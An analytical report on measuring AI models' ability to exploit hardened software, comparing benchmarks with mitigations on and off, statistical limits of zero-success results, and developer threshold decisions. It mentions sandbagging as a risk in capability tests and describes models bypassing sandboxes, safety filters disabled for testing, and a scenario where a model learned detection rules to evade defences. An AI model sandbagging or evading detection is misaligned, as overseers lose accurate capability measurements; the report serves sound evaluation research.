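Regulators, developers and evaluators have all endorsed some version of a margin. Under the European Commission's code, companies decide whether a risk is acceptable using a safety margin that has to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and attackers who get around the safeguards. If a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable, it has to act before it proceeds. The code does not mention mitigations missing from the test targets. Never asking the model to bypass a mitigation is a little different from testing it poorly, but it leaves the same kind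 of uncertainty.

Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If rapid progress makes its "safety buffer" inadequate, it may test more often or adjust the alerts. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches the level, where it considers this appropriate. An example framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also includes "appropriate safety margins".

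Under this approach, success against an unhardened target is a natural alert, and a developer that gives it almost no weight loses that warning.

However, a developer should not present such a warning as a threshold crossing. If it announces a crossing when it means "close enough to worry", readers will overestimate the model and have trouble interpreting the announcement when a later model does cross. The developer also risks counting the safety margin twice. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies have tiered thresholds, which trigger safeguards well before the risk becomes intolerable. Such a threshold already contains a margin, and treating easier successes as equivalent to reaching it adds a second one, which may be sensible but needs its own justification.

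Developers can also easily change their margins. If a model sets off one of Google's alerts but the company judges it still far from the critical level, the response may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense if the alert was too sensitive, but it also lets a developer shrink the margin after seeing the result, so outsiders would need to know the original threshold and the reason for the change.

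Early safeguards also hurt defenders. Bajaj and colleagues complain that the restrictions on leading models hamper defensive research even for people the companies have vetted. In their experience, safeguards can stop a long analysis partway or switch it to another model without warning, and even maintaining a website that lists reported vulnerabilities can trigger them. These models find flaws that software makers then fix, so restricting the models too early can leave some software less secure.

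A developer can reduce this burden by treating preparation and restriction as separate steps. It can design and test the safeguards, tighten security around the model and schedule a test with the mitigations on without blocking any users. Google's procedure allows this, since an alert leads first to a closer assessment and a response plan.

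## Why some would test only the standard configuration

People who discount success against unhardened targets have to estimate how a model would have done with the mitigations on, and so do critics of the discount. A third group thinks nobody can make that estimate reliably, so they would leave the mitigations on and test whether the model gets past them.

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley make the argument most clearly in *ExploitBench*, where they write that tests without the protections users normally have "change the capability being measured". GPT-5.4's attack on V8 in ExploitGym is a good example, because the model would have needed a different exploit if the heap sandbox had been on. Its success on the easier target is evidence about a different task, and nobody knows how well success at one predicts success at the other.

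Experts can't reliably estimate that rate either. Lee once discussed an unusual plan for exploiting one of the benchmark's bugs with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview later carried out exactly that plan. Lee and Brumley mention other cases in which experienced exploit researchers expected a bug to be much less useful to an attacker than it was to the model. If specialists misjudge individual bugs they know well, a developer's estimate of how often a missing sandbox would have stopped a model deserves little confidence.

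Lee and Brumley think ExploitGym's way of checking success suits a benchmark that measures how many bugs lead to any code execution, but they wanted to know how close a model comes to attacking the software people actually run.

### A ladder of 16 abilities

ExploitBench consists of 41 known bugs in V8. For each one, the model gets the source code of the vulnerable version, tools for building and debugging it, a short description and the patch that fixed the bug. It does not get an input that triggers the bug. It can modify its own copy of V8 to experiment, but the grader runs each submission on separate release builds with the heap sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries on.

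The model has 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns instead of time or money because prices and speeds vary between providers for reasons unrelated to ability. Each model gets three attempts at a bug, and its result includes everything it achieved in any of them.

The grader does not give a single pass or fail. It checks for 16 abilities, called flags, in five tiers:

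- Coverage (two flags): the input makes V8 run the code that the patch later changed.
- Triggering (three flags): the input makes the vulnerable version misbehave in a way that the fixed version does not.
- Engine abilities (four flags): the model can, for example, read and write memory inside the heap sandbox.
- Process abilities (five flags): the model can locate, read or write memory outside the heap sandbox.
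- Control (two flags): the model can redirect the program to a chosen address, or run its own code.

The checks are automatic. To test whether an exploit can read memory, the grader puts a random number in memory and checks whether the exploit returns it. To show code execution, the exploit has to rename V8's main thread to a random string, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. The grader runs each exploit three times with different memory layouts and gives credit only if all three runs succeed, so an exploit that depends on an address being right once fails. Models submitted 429 attempts with fixed addresses, and none received credit.

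### Where the models stopped

Lee and Brumley tested nine models in May 2026. For each model and tier, the table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which the model earned at least one flag. The last column counts only code execution.

| Model | Coverage | Triggering | Engine abilities | Process abilities | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
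| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, the only one of the nine models not available to the public, ran its own code on 18 bugs. GPT-5.5 gained some process abilities on two bugs, but Lee and Brumley describe only one as a heap sandbox bypass. On that bug, it could redirect the program but fell just short of running its own code, which it did only with Codex, OpenAI's agent software.

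A pass-or-fail test of code execution would have given all eight public models a zero. The ladder separates Haiku 4.5, which rarely triggered a bug, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could often manipulate memory inside the sandbox but never escaped it. This is a large difference for a developer judging how close a model is to a threshold.

The ladder also shows why a single discount for all models would mislead, since one that suited some models would be badly wrong for others. Lee and Brumley treat a success in ExploitGym's default setup, which has the mitigations off, as roughly equivalent to gaining engine abilities in their own setup. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained engine abilities on 16 bugs and GPT-5.5 on 13, yet only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox. Mythos Preview gained engine abilities on 35 bugs and ran its own code on about half as many, whereas Gemini never ran its own code. The equivalence with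 ExploitGym is loose, however, because a model needs only one of the four flags to count as having engine abilities, and one flag may be well short of a working exploit.

Averages can hide these differences again. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts the average share of the 16 flags that a model earns. A model that earned every flag in the lower three tiers on every bug would score 56% without leaving the sandbox. When Brumley announced the benchmark for Bugcrowd, a security company where he also works, he claimed that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox for around half of the bugs. The paper's results do not support this. Similar confusion may explain the claim, because GPT-5.5 did gain engine abilities inside the sandbox on about half of the bugs when it had coaching or Codex.

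Cheng and colleagues give a higher figure for Mythos Preview, 21 bugs instead of 18, because they add runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep working or to wrap up. They also write that Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the results to Lee and Brumley for verification, but the paper states that Anthropic had no involvement in the measurements. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though automatic grading leaves a developer less room to influence the result than human grading would.

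### Android exploits with the mitigations on

In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) applied the same principle to phones. They complain that earlier evaluations often disabled mitigations such as KASLR and gave the agent an input that triggered the bug. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, received only a public patch for the Linux kernel, on which Android is based. It had to trigger the bug from an ordinary app without special permissions, then build an app that took full control of the phone.

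The app had to succeed against the phone's normal defences. Besides KASLR, these included control-flow integrity, which restricts where the kernel can jump when it calls a function indirectly, and processor features that keep the kernel from running code in an app's memory or freely accessing that memory. The phone also used SELinux, which limits what an app can do, and seccomp, which limits the requests it can make to the kernel.

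While it worked, the agent had debugging tools and administrator access on a virtual phone, but no web search, so it couldn't look up published exploits. The finished app had to work without those tools or that access on a fresh virtual phone that the agent could not reach. An automatic checker with no language model tested whether the app had gained full control, switched SELinux to a mode that blocks nothing, and read a protected secret. A separate AI reviewer then confirmed that each successful app had used the intended bug.

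Shehada and Qian started with 10,301 kernel vulnerabilities disclosed between January 2024 and September 2026. Most were in parts of Linux that Android doesn't use or apps can't reach, and screening left 152 candidates. The agent triggered 38 of them from an ordinary app and produced verified exploits for 17. The median successful exploit took 14.3 hours of agent work and $321 in model use. Including failures and screening, the cost per exploit was $1,692.

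The exploits were mostly reliable. Their median success rate was 90% over ten fresh trials each, although two worked three times or fewer. When Shehada and Qian had the agent adapt nine of the exploits to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones, it succeeded in 12 of 14 trials.

In five of the 21 failures, the agent concluded that the bug offered no way to take over the phone. In the other 16 it reached the $1,250 spending limit, usually after it had built part of an exploit. It often got something working with the debugging tools but could not make it work without them. For one bug, a program launched from a developer shell took full control of the virtual phone, but the exploit stopped working when the agent turned it into an app, because the app's memory was arranged differently. This would have counted as a success in a test that allowed the developer shell, even with every mitigation on. The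 attacker's starting position can therefore matter as much as the list of mitigations.

KASLR was hardly a barrier on these devices, because researchers had already shown how to bypass it on Pixel phones and on the virtual phone used in the study. Anyone who tested with KASLR off and then discounted the results for it would have overcorrected. Attacks usually start by leaking the addresses they need, but five of the exploits first disabled or corrupted SELinux, then used the debugging features this opened up to find the addresses. Someone adding up the difficulty of bypassing each mitigation would struggle to predict a route like that.

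These results are strong evidence that a public model can exploit known kernel bugs on phones as people use them. However, they cover only the last part of an attack, because the attacker's app is already installed. A criminal would first have to break into another app or persuade someone to install their own.

### Objections to testing only this way

A hard test gives little warning if most models score zero on it. In May 2026, a developer who had looked only at code execution on ExploitBench would have seen no difference between GPT-5.5 and much weaker models. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, so the benchmark could no longer measure a stronger model. Scoring the steps before code execution shows progress earlier, but Lee and Brumley had to build their checks into V8, and another engine would need its own. A test without mitigations is easier to build for many programs, so it remains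 a useful early signal.

Cost is a weaker objection for a large developer. Lee and Brumley report an average cost of $204 per attempt. At that rate, Mythos Preview's 123 attempts without coaching would have cost about $25,000. Shehada and Qian had spent about $29,000 on model use by the time they had verified the 17 exploits, and they spent more afterwards to make the exploits reliable and adapt them.

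A failure with the mitigations on is not conclusive either. Lee and Brumley argue that the public models failed to escape the sandbox because they lacked the ability, not because they ran out of turns. The models' failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, and Mythos Preview succeeded within it. This is reasonable evidence about those models, but the result also depended on the surrounding software. With coaching, GPT-5.5 gained engine abilities on 22 bugs instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gained them on 8 instead of 16. Opus 4.7 gained process abilities on one bug with coaching and on none without it. In the Android study, most failures came from the spending limit, so Shehada and Qian call their 17 exploits a lower bound.

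Both studies give the agent the patch for a known bug. This makes the lower tiers of ExploitBench much easier, because the patch shows where the flaw is and often includes a test that triggers it. More importantly, neither study requires the model to find a new vulnerability, as OpenAI's exploit route to Critical does. For other threats, the patch is a realistic starting point. In the eight cases where a fix reached a Pixel phone during the Android study, it arrived a median of 181 days after the public Linux patch. Attackers had access to the same patches during that delay, and Discord's outdated copy of Chrome gave them a similar opportunity.

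V8 is also only one target, and an unusually well-defended one. Even within V8, the public models did much better on type confusion in WebAssembly, where the engine treats one kind of data as another, than on errors in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Brumley acknowledges in his announcement for Bugcrowd that the benchmark does not measure easier targets, and he expects public models could already fully exploit some of them. The Android study covers a very different target, but it used a different model and budget, so comparing the two success rates would reveal little about which target is harder.

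Old bugs may also appear in a model's training data. Random memory layouts prevent a model from earning credit with copied addresses, but it could still remember a technique. Lee and Brumley saw models use remembered techniques, much as a human researcher would, and they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation. Brumley's best counterexample is a bug that Mythos Preview exploited even though no public exploit was available.

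To address this concern, OpenAI built a newer set of 20 V8 bugs dating from June to August 2026. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the finished model, Astra scored 39% on this set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original benchmark but 5.5% on the newer set, or 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Memorisation may explain part of these drops, but the newer set also differs in that it includes official releases of Chrome for Linux and some of its bugs may not allow code execution.

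The heap sandbox may also have become harder to escape. V8's developers described the version in Chrome 123, from early 2024, as a sort of "beta" that was not yet a strong security boundary. ExploitBench tests each bug in the version of V8 that contained it, so older bugs are tested against an older sandbox. The bug on which GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox dates from 2024. Even with all the mitigations on, a standard configuration from that year may not be a good substitute for the current one.

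The most awkward objection for Lee and Brumley is that their own benchmark, ExploitBench, leaves out the process sandbox. They describe its setup as "the same configuration as found in real life", but it uses V8's stand-alone shell, which has no such sandbox. Wang and colleagues use the same shell in ExploitGym. Cheng and colleagues compare the highest result on ExploitBench to taking over an entire browser tab.

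Mythos Preview's 18 successes are therefore direct evidence that it can escape the heap sandbox, but they don't show whether it could escape the process sandbox. By Lee and Brumley's reasoning, nobody should answer that question with an estimate. A developer who wants to claim that a model can or cannot take over a computer through Chrome has to test the whole browser, as OpenAI did with Astra in separate expert-led tests.

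## How far mitigations reduce success and what can be inferred

Researchers can measure how much mitigations matter by giving a model the same bug twice, first with the mitigations off and then with them on. Two teams have done this for more than a handful of bugs. In the larger test, turning the mitigations on eliminated 71% of the strongest model's successes and all the successes of the four weakest models. These figures are useful for deciding how much to discount success against unhardened targets, but a discount that fits one model can be far too large for another.

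### The same bugs with the mitigations on

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 520 use bugs in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues first ran seven models on every task with the mitigations off and a two-hour limit. They then had each model retry the tasks it had solved, this time with the mitigations on.

This is a cleaner comparison than one between ExploitGym and ExploitBench scores. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, ExploitBench is harder partly because protections such as the V8 sandbox stay enabled and partly because the agent gets less information about the bug. A lower score on ExploitBench could come from either difference.

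The table shows how many exploits each model produced with the mitigations off and how many of those it repeated with them on. The retention rate is the share it repeated.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | All tasks | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 | 17.5% |
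| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 | 12 → 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 | 7 → 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 → 0 | 0% |

Models that solved more tasks with the mitigations off also still solved a larger share of those tasks with the mitigations on, so the unhardened score understates the differences between strong models. Mythos Preview solved 31% more tasks than GPT-5.5 with the mitigations off, but more than twice as many with them on.

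The rates also vary by target, and in opposite directions for the two models. Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 exploits but only 25% of its kernel exploits, while GPT-5.5 kept 11% and 36%. The kernel counts are small, but the gap between the models on V8 is too large to attribute to chance. A developer therefore can't assume that a mitigation reduces success by the same proportion for every model.

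Some of the successful bypasses used methods that were already public. In V8, for instance, agents escaped the heap sandbox through publicly described weaknesses. This is realistic because attackers can read the same descriptions, but the escapes may not work on the current version of V8.

### Why the retention rates are uncertain

An agent that solves a task once may fail the next time even if the target hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues re-ran only tasks that each model had just solved, so some failures would have been likely even with the mitigations off. They would have needed to re-run the same tasks without mitigations to find out how many, but they do not report such a control. Their retention rates therefore combine the effect of the mitigations with ordinary variation between runs, and make the mitigations look more effective than they are.

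A control would have been fairly cheap. GPT-5.5's successful runs cost about $23 each, and its runs overall averaged about $35, so repeating its 120 successes would have cost roughly $2,800 to $4,100.

The re-run also left out every task a model had failed the first time, though some of those failures were due to bad luck or lack of time. The overlap figures in the ExploitGym paper imply that the seven models solved 190 different tasks between them in the two-hour runs. Adding six-hour runs by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised the total to 239. Opus 4.6 levelled off at roughly 15 successes within half an hour, so Mythos Preview must have contributed most of the 49 extra tasks. It might have solved some of them with the mitigations on, but nobody tested that, so its 45 successes in the re-run are a minimum.

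The totals also exclude exploits that used a different bug from the intended one. Mythos Preview captured the secret on 226 tasks but used a different bug on 69 of them. GPT-5.5 captured it on 210 and used a different bug on 90. Excluding these exploits makes sense for measuring how well mitigations prevent exploitation of a particular bug. However, an attacker can use any bug that works, and a mitigation that blocks exploitation of one may not block exploitation of another.

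ExploitGym, on the other hand, has no process sandbox, so it understates how much mitigations would reduce success in practice. If 29% of a model's exploits still work under these conditions, fewer would probably work against a complete browser.

### CyberBinGym

The second test lacks the same control, but its data can be used to estimate how much of the loss is chance. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a compiled program and its patched version, without source code or a description of the flaw. Attackers are in this position after a software update, when comparing the two versions can reveal what the update fixed. The benchmark has 100 tasks from 53 open-source projects.

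OpenAI's GPT-5.6 triggered the target flaw on 88 tasks and produced a working exploit on 20. Claude Opus 5 produced six exploits and Kimi K3 none. The researchers then rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, adding stack canaries, support for randomised program addresses, non-executable stacks and two further compiler protections. GPT-5.6 exploited two of the rebuilt programs, or 10%.

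For both an image decoder and a web protocol library, GPT-5.6 avoided the data that the protections guard. It worked out the decoder's memory layout from addresses in diagnostic messages, which an attacker might not see on a real system. For the library, it dealt with the remaining uncertainty about addresses by connecting repeatedly. On a third program, the canary stopped an exploit that had worked before. GPT-5.6 could not guess the canary value a piece at a time because the program chose a new one for each connection.

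The protections do not account for the whole fall from 20 to two. With them on, GPT-5.6 also triggered fewer of the target flaws, 15 instead of 18. The researchers checked for crashes on separate builds, so the protections could not have affected that count directly. Some runs also failed because of problems delivering the exploit to the target. Wijayadi and colleagues therefore write that the difference "does not isolate the effect of hardening alone".

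Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much was chance. They ran GPT-5.6 three times on a set of 20 tasks without the added protections. It exploited the program in 11.7% of the tasks in an average run, 20% in at least one of two runs and 25% in at least one of three. These figures imply that it succeeded once on three tasks, twice on two and never on the other 15. So if GPT-5.6 exploited a program in one run, the chance that it also did so in another was two in seven, or 29%.

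At that rate, re-running the 20 original exploits without the new protections would have produced about six successes. The protections would then have cut successes from six to two, a reduction of about two-thirds rather than nine-tenths. This estimate rests on five solved tasks, so it could easily be far off.

The 29% happens to match Mythos Preview's retention rate in ExploitGym, but mitigations may still have reduced Mythos Preview's success there. CyberBinGym withholds the source code, which probably makes success less repeatable, and the mitigations clearly broke GPT-5.4's V8 exploit in ExploitGym. Still, the comparison shows why a retention rate measured without a control should not be treated as the chance of a bypass.

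### Ruling a model out with an easy target

In full, the product p × q from the argument for the discount is:

P(success, hardened) = P(success, unhardened) × P(bypass given that success)

Comparing a model's results with mitigations on and off assumes that whatever it can do with them on, it could also do with them off. This is usually safe, because an exploit that works against randomized addresses still works when the addresses are fixed. Both tests also have to use the same tasks, time and tools. A model given six hours on the hardened target could do better than it did in two hours on the unhardened one.

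The retention rate estimates the last term, the bypass rate, but the estimate is too low unless a model that solves a task once would solve it every time. For instance, if the model would repeat only half of its exploits on a second attempt with the mitigations off, a retention rate of 20% means a bypass rate of about 40%.

When nobody has tested whether a model can bypass the mitigations, its hardened success rate could be anywhere between zero and its unhardened rate. Opus 4.6 solved 15 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks with the mitigations off, so its hardened rate could be between 0 and 1.7%. Mythos Preview solved 157, so its hardened rate could be between 0 and 17.5%.

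Suppose a threshold required a model to solve 3% of these tasks with the mitigations on. Opus 4.6's result would put it below the threshold without any further test. Mythos Preview's first result would leave the question open, but the re-run would put it above the threshold, since 45 successes are 5% of the tasks. Actual thresholds contain no such number, but the same reasoning applies. Failure on easy targets helps rule a model out, but success on them doesn't show whether the model would meet a threshold set for hardened targets.

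Developers' safety arguments often depend on failures of this kind. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could make such an argument explicitly for cyber. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The template uses an "inability" argument, which relies on what the model can't do even without safeguards.

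The argument starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divides it into more specific claims:

- The developer lists ways in which the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
- For each of these it chooses test tasks, and a score that would indicate a real increase in what the attacker can do.
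- It runs the tests and argues that the model scored too low to cause concern, and that the testers tried hard enough to get its best performance.

Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest routes to harm. If a model can't help with the least demanding attacks, it is unlikely to be dangerous in more demanding ones. A test on an unhardened target can support the same inference, as long as that target is easier than the real one in every respect that matters. They consider a set of tasks adequate if failing it implies that the corresponding danger is of no concern, and they don't require that passing it implies danger.

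If the model passes the test, the developer can no longer use the inability argument for that route. The developer may still be able to show that the model is safe to release, but it needs a different argument, such as one based on safeguards. It could also restore the inability argument with a harder test that the model fails.

They also warn that a developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks its model does badly on. Hardened targets are an obvious choice. A failure with the mitigations off is more convincing evidence of inability, because the model had a better chance of succeeding.

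### When a failure counts

A failure supports an inability argument only if the testers brought out the model's real ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that testers can ever be sure they have done so. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of a benchmark's buffer overflows. With better surrounding software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the 5% was far below its limit.

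Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations set lower bounds on a model's ability but not upper bounds. Taken strictly, this means that failing an evaluation could never show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people, because the danger then depends on what attackers can get the model to do. If evaluators are better at this than the attackers, a model's failure in their tests is evidence that the attackers would fail too. They think current evaluations fall short of that standard, and that matching the skill of a well-resourced state would be especially hard.

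Several failures in the ExploitGym results are weak evidence about ability. Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than half as many as the older Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues found from its records that it often stopped early after deciding that a bug was not exploitable. Its average run cost $3.40, compared with almost $22 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons, and these also count as failures.

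GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. It solved no tasks with OpenAI's default safety filters on and 120 with them off. In 88% of cases, the filters blocked the model before it had used any tools. The zero is good evidence that the filters worked under ordinary prompting, but no evidence that the model lacked the ability to solve the tasks.

Opus 4.6's failures are more informative because a lack of time does not explain its low score. It made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, even when it had six hours. Better tools or human guidance might still have raised the score.

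Goemans and colleagues would match the testing effort to the attacker being represented. Limited prompting may be enough to represent an unskilled user. To represent a sophisticated group, testers should add tools, train the model on relevant examples and keep improving the setup until further work brings little gain. Testers should also consider that the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Training it on successful solutions may expose this, but can fail if those solutions are poor or the model would have used a different method.

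A developer will rarely be certain about any of these points. The template treats each claim as true or false, with attaching probabilities as a suggested alternative. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies that alternative to a cyber inability argument, using an existing assurance method to express confidence in the main claim as a probability.

Giving each assumption a probability would show where an inference from tests on unhardened targets is weak. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its tests brought out the model's full ability and 90% sure that its tasks represent the real danger. If these doubts are independent, it can be only 81% sure of both. An untested bypass would need its own probability, and the developer would have to say where that number came from.

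### Borrowing a discount from another model

A developer might try to estimate that number from earlier models. For example, if it had tested Mythos Preview only with the mitigations off, it could use the retention rates of the older GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to predict how many of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits would still work with them on.

GPT-5.4 had kept three of 54, or 5.6%. Applied to 157 exploits, that rate predicts about nine survivors.

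None of Opus 4.6's 15 exploits survived the mitigations. Taken literally, a survival rate of zero predicts no survivors among 157 exploits, but a careful developer would allow for the small sample by asking how high the true rate, r, could be. The chance of 15 failures in a row is (1 − r)^15. This falls to 5% when r is about 18%, so 18% is the 95% upper bound. For 157 exploits, that bound predicts at most about 28 survivors on average.

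Wang and colleagues counted 45 survivors, five times the prediction from GPT-5.4 and well above even the cautious figure from Opus 4.6. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, since 45 would be more than three standard deviations above the expected number if the true rate were 18%. A discount taken from either weaker model was therefore too large.

The result is the same for V8 alone, where the mix of targets can't explain the difference. None of GPT-5.4's 15 V8 exploits survived the mitigations, so the upper bound on its survival rate is again 18%. At that rate, at most seven of Mythos Preview's 38 V8 exploits would be expected to survive, but 17 did.

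The prediction assumes that the models share a retention rate, that results on different tasks are independent, and that mitigations are equally hard to bypass on the tasks each model solved. The last assumption is doubtful because Mythos Preview solved many tasks that the weaker models did not, and harder tasks may also have harder bypasses. If they do, its retention rate should have been lower than theirs, which makes the result more striking.

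The models also worked under different conditions. Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview received adjusted instructions in an additional file, whereas Cheng and colleagues write that all the models had identical prompts. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 itself. Better instructions could account for part of Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.4.

Without a control, the example also can't establish that Mythos Preview is better at bypassing mitigations. A stronger model may just repeat its successes more reliably. Either way, a developer's prediction of the hardened score is too low.

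Such predictions don't always fail. The bound from Opus 4.6 would have allowed about 22 surviving exploits for GPT-5.5, which had 21. But GPT-5.4's rate would have predicted only seven, even though GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the same developer. Only three models had any surviving exploits, which is too little data to work out how the rate changes with ability, so a developer that wants a discount for a new model has to measure it on that model.

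### Repeated attempts

All the ExploitGym figures come from one attempt per task, but an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. At GPT-5.5's average cost of about $35 per attempt, 100 attempts would cost around $3,500.

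A low bypass rate is weak protection when attackers can easily retry. An attacker who develops an exploit on their own machine can fail as often as their budget allows. Failing against a live target is riskier, because a crash may alert the defenders.

The formula overestimates success if p is an average over tasks of very different difficulty. In CyberBinGym, the average success rate of 11.7% predicts that GPT-5.6 would exploit 31% of the tasks at least once in three runs, but it exploited 25%. The second and third runs helped on some tasks, but 15 of the 20 remained unsolved. If a model cannot get past a particular sandbox, p is zero for that task and more attempts don't help.

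A developer usually can't tell whether p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero or just very small. If n independent attempts all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

The zeros in ExploitGym's retention rates are therefore compatible with quite different true rates. Opus 4.6 repeated none of its 15 exploits, so its true rate could be up to 18%. The limit is 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which repeated none of 12, and 35% for Opus 4.7, which repeated none of seven. GLM-5.1 had only four exploits to repeat, so its true rate could be above 50%, higher than the rate measured for Mythos Preview.

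*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful answers. A model that gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts may still give them at a rate of up to 0.57%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a standard set of 313 prompts would elicit none 73% of the time.

Combining the two formulas shows that if n attempts fail and p is at its upper bound, an attacker who makes another n attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. So 100 failures in a row don't rule out a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. To claim with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of succeeding is at most 5%, the developer needs about 58 failed attempts for every one the attacker can make.

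Readers also need to know what a developer counted as an attempt. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares developers' published results of zero or near zero. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a task as solved if any of five to 30 attempts succeeded. If a developer reports only "0%", without stating the number of attempts or how it rounded, readers can't calculate a bound.

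### Testing the steps separately

Because complete attacks are rare, a developer may prefer to test each step separately. For example, it could give the model control of a browser's page-handling process and ask it only to escape the sandbox. This would directly measure the model's ability to escape, even if it seldom gets that far unaided.

How much safety zero successes then imply depends on what an attacker loses after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a four-step task, using results that Google DeepMind published for its Gemini 1.0 models, which failed all ten runs at each step of a task unrelated to exploits. The aim is to claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%.

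If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the record supports that claim for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. A more exact calculation raises this to 185. If the attacker keeps every completed step, the record supports it for only ten attempts.

Exploit development is closer to the second case. An agent that has gained control of memory can save its code and try one sandbox escape after another without repeating the earlier work. A live attack may be closer to the first case, because a crash can force the attacker to start again with new memory addresses.

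Both calculations assume that the model does no better in a real attack than it does from the starting points the testers prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests don't check this, and cite earlier work that found that estimates built from separate steps can understate success on the whole task. In a browser, a model that wrote the first exploit itself may know more about the process it controls than one given someone else's exploit. It may also have chosen its first bug because that bug makes the escape easier.

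## OpenAI's threshold judgments and what outside evaluators made of them

Between April and September 2026, OpenAI rated three models against its cyber thresholds, placing GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at High, then GPT-6 Astra at Critical. Each decision about Critical depended mainly on whether the model could find and exploit new flaws in hardened software. Outside evaluators also tested all three models, but they mostly reported what the models could do and left the rating to OpenAI.

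### GPT-5.5 and the VulnLMP test

OpenAI had treated its leading models as High since February, so the question about GPT-5.5 was whether it had reached Critical. OpenAI concluded that it had not and gave its reasons in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the report on testing and safeguards that it published with the model in April.

One result in the card could suggest otherwise. In OpenAI's cyber range, a set of emulated computer networks, the model has to plan an attack, exploit weaknesses like those in real networks and combine them to reach a goal. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4. One scenario that GPT-5.4 had failed required the model to discover the network's detection rules and use them to avoid setting off its defences.

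The scoring was generous, however. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times and counted it as passed if the model succeeded at least once. A model that succeeds in only 5% of its attempts at a scenario would pass it more often than not. OpenAI also describes several of the scenarios as basic or simple.

VulnLMP, OpenAI's most open-ended cyber test, is much closer to the definition of Critical. The model receives the source code of widely used, hardened programs, including browsers. It also gets tools that let it pursue many lines of research at once over long periods. It has to choose where to look, find a flaw and try to turn it into an exploit. A crash counts only as a lead, and a verifier outside the model's control has to confirm any more serious result.

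GPT-5.5 kept up research campaigns for several days, reproduced crashes and worked out their causes. In its best runs, it could read or change memory in hardened targets or disrupt their control flow. But it never produced a full exploit chain, and OpenAI wrote that the model made no working critical-severity exploit for any of the tested software "in standard configurations".

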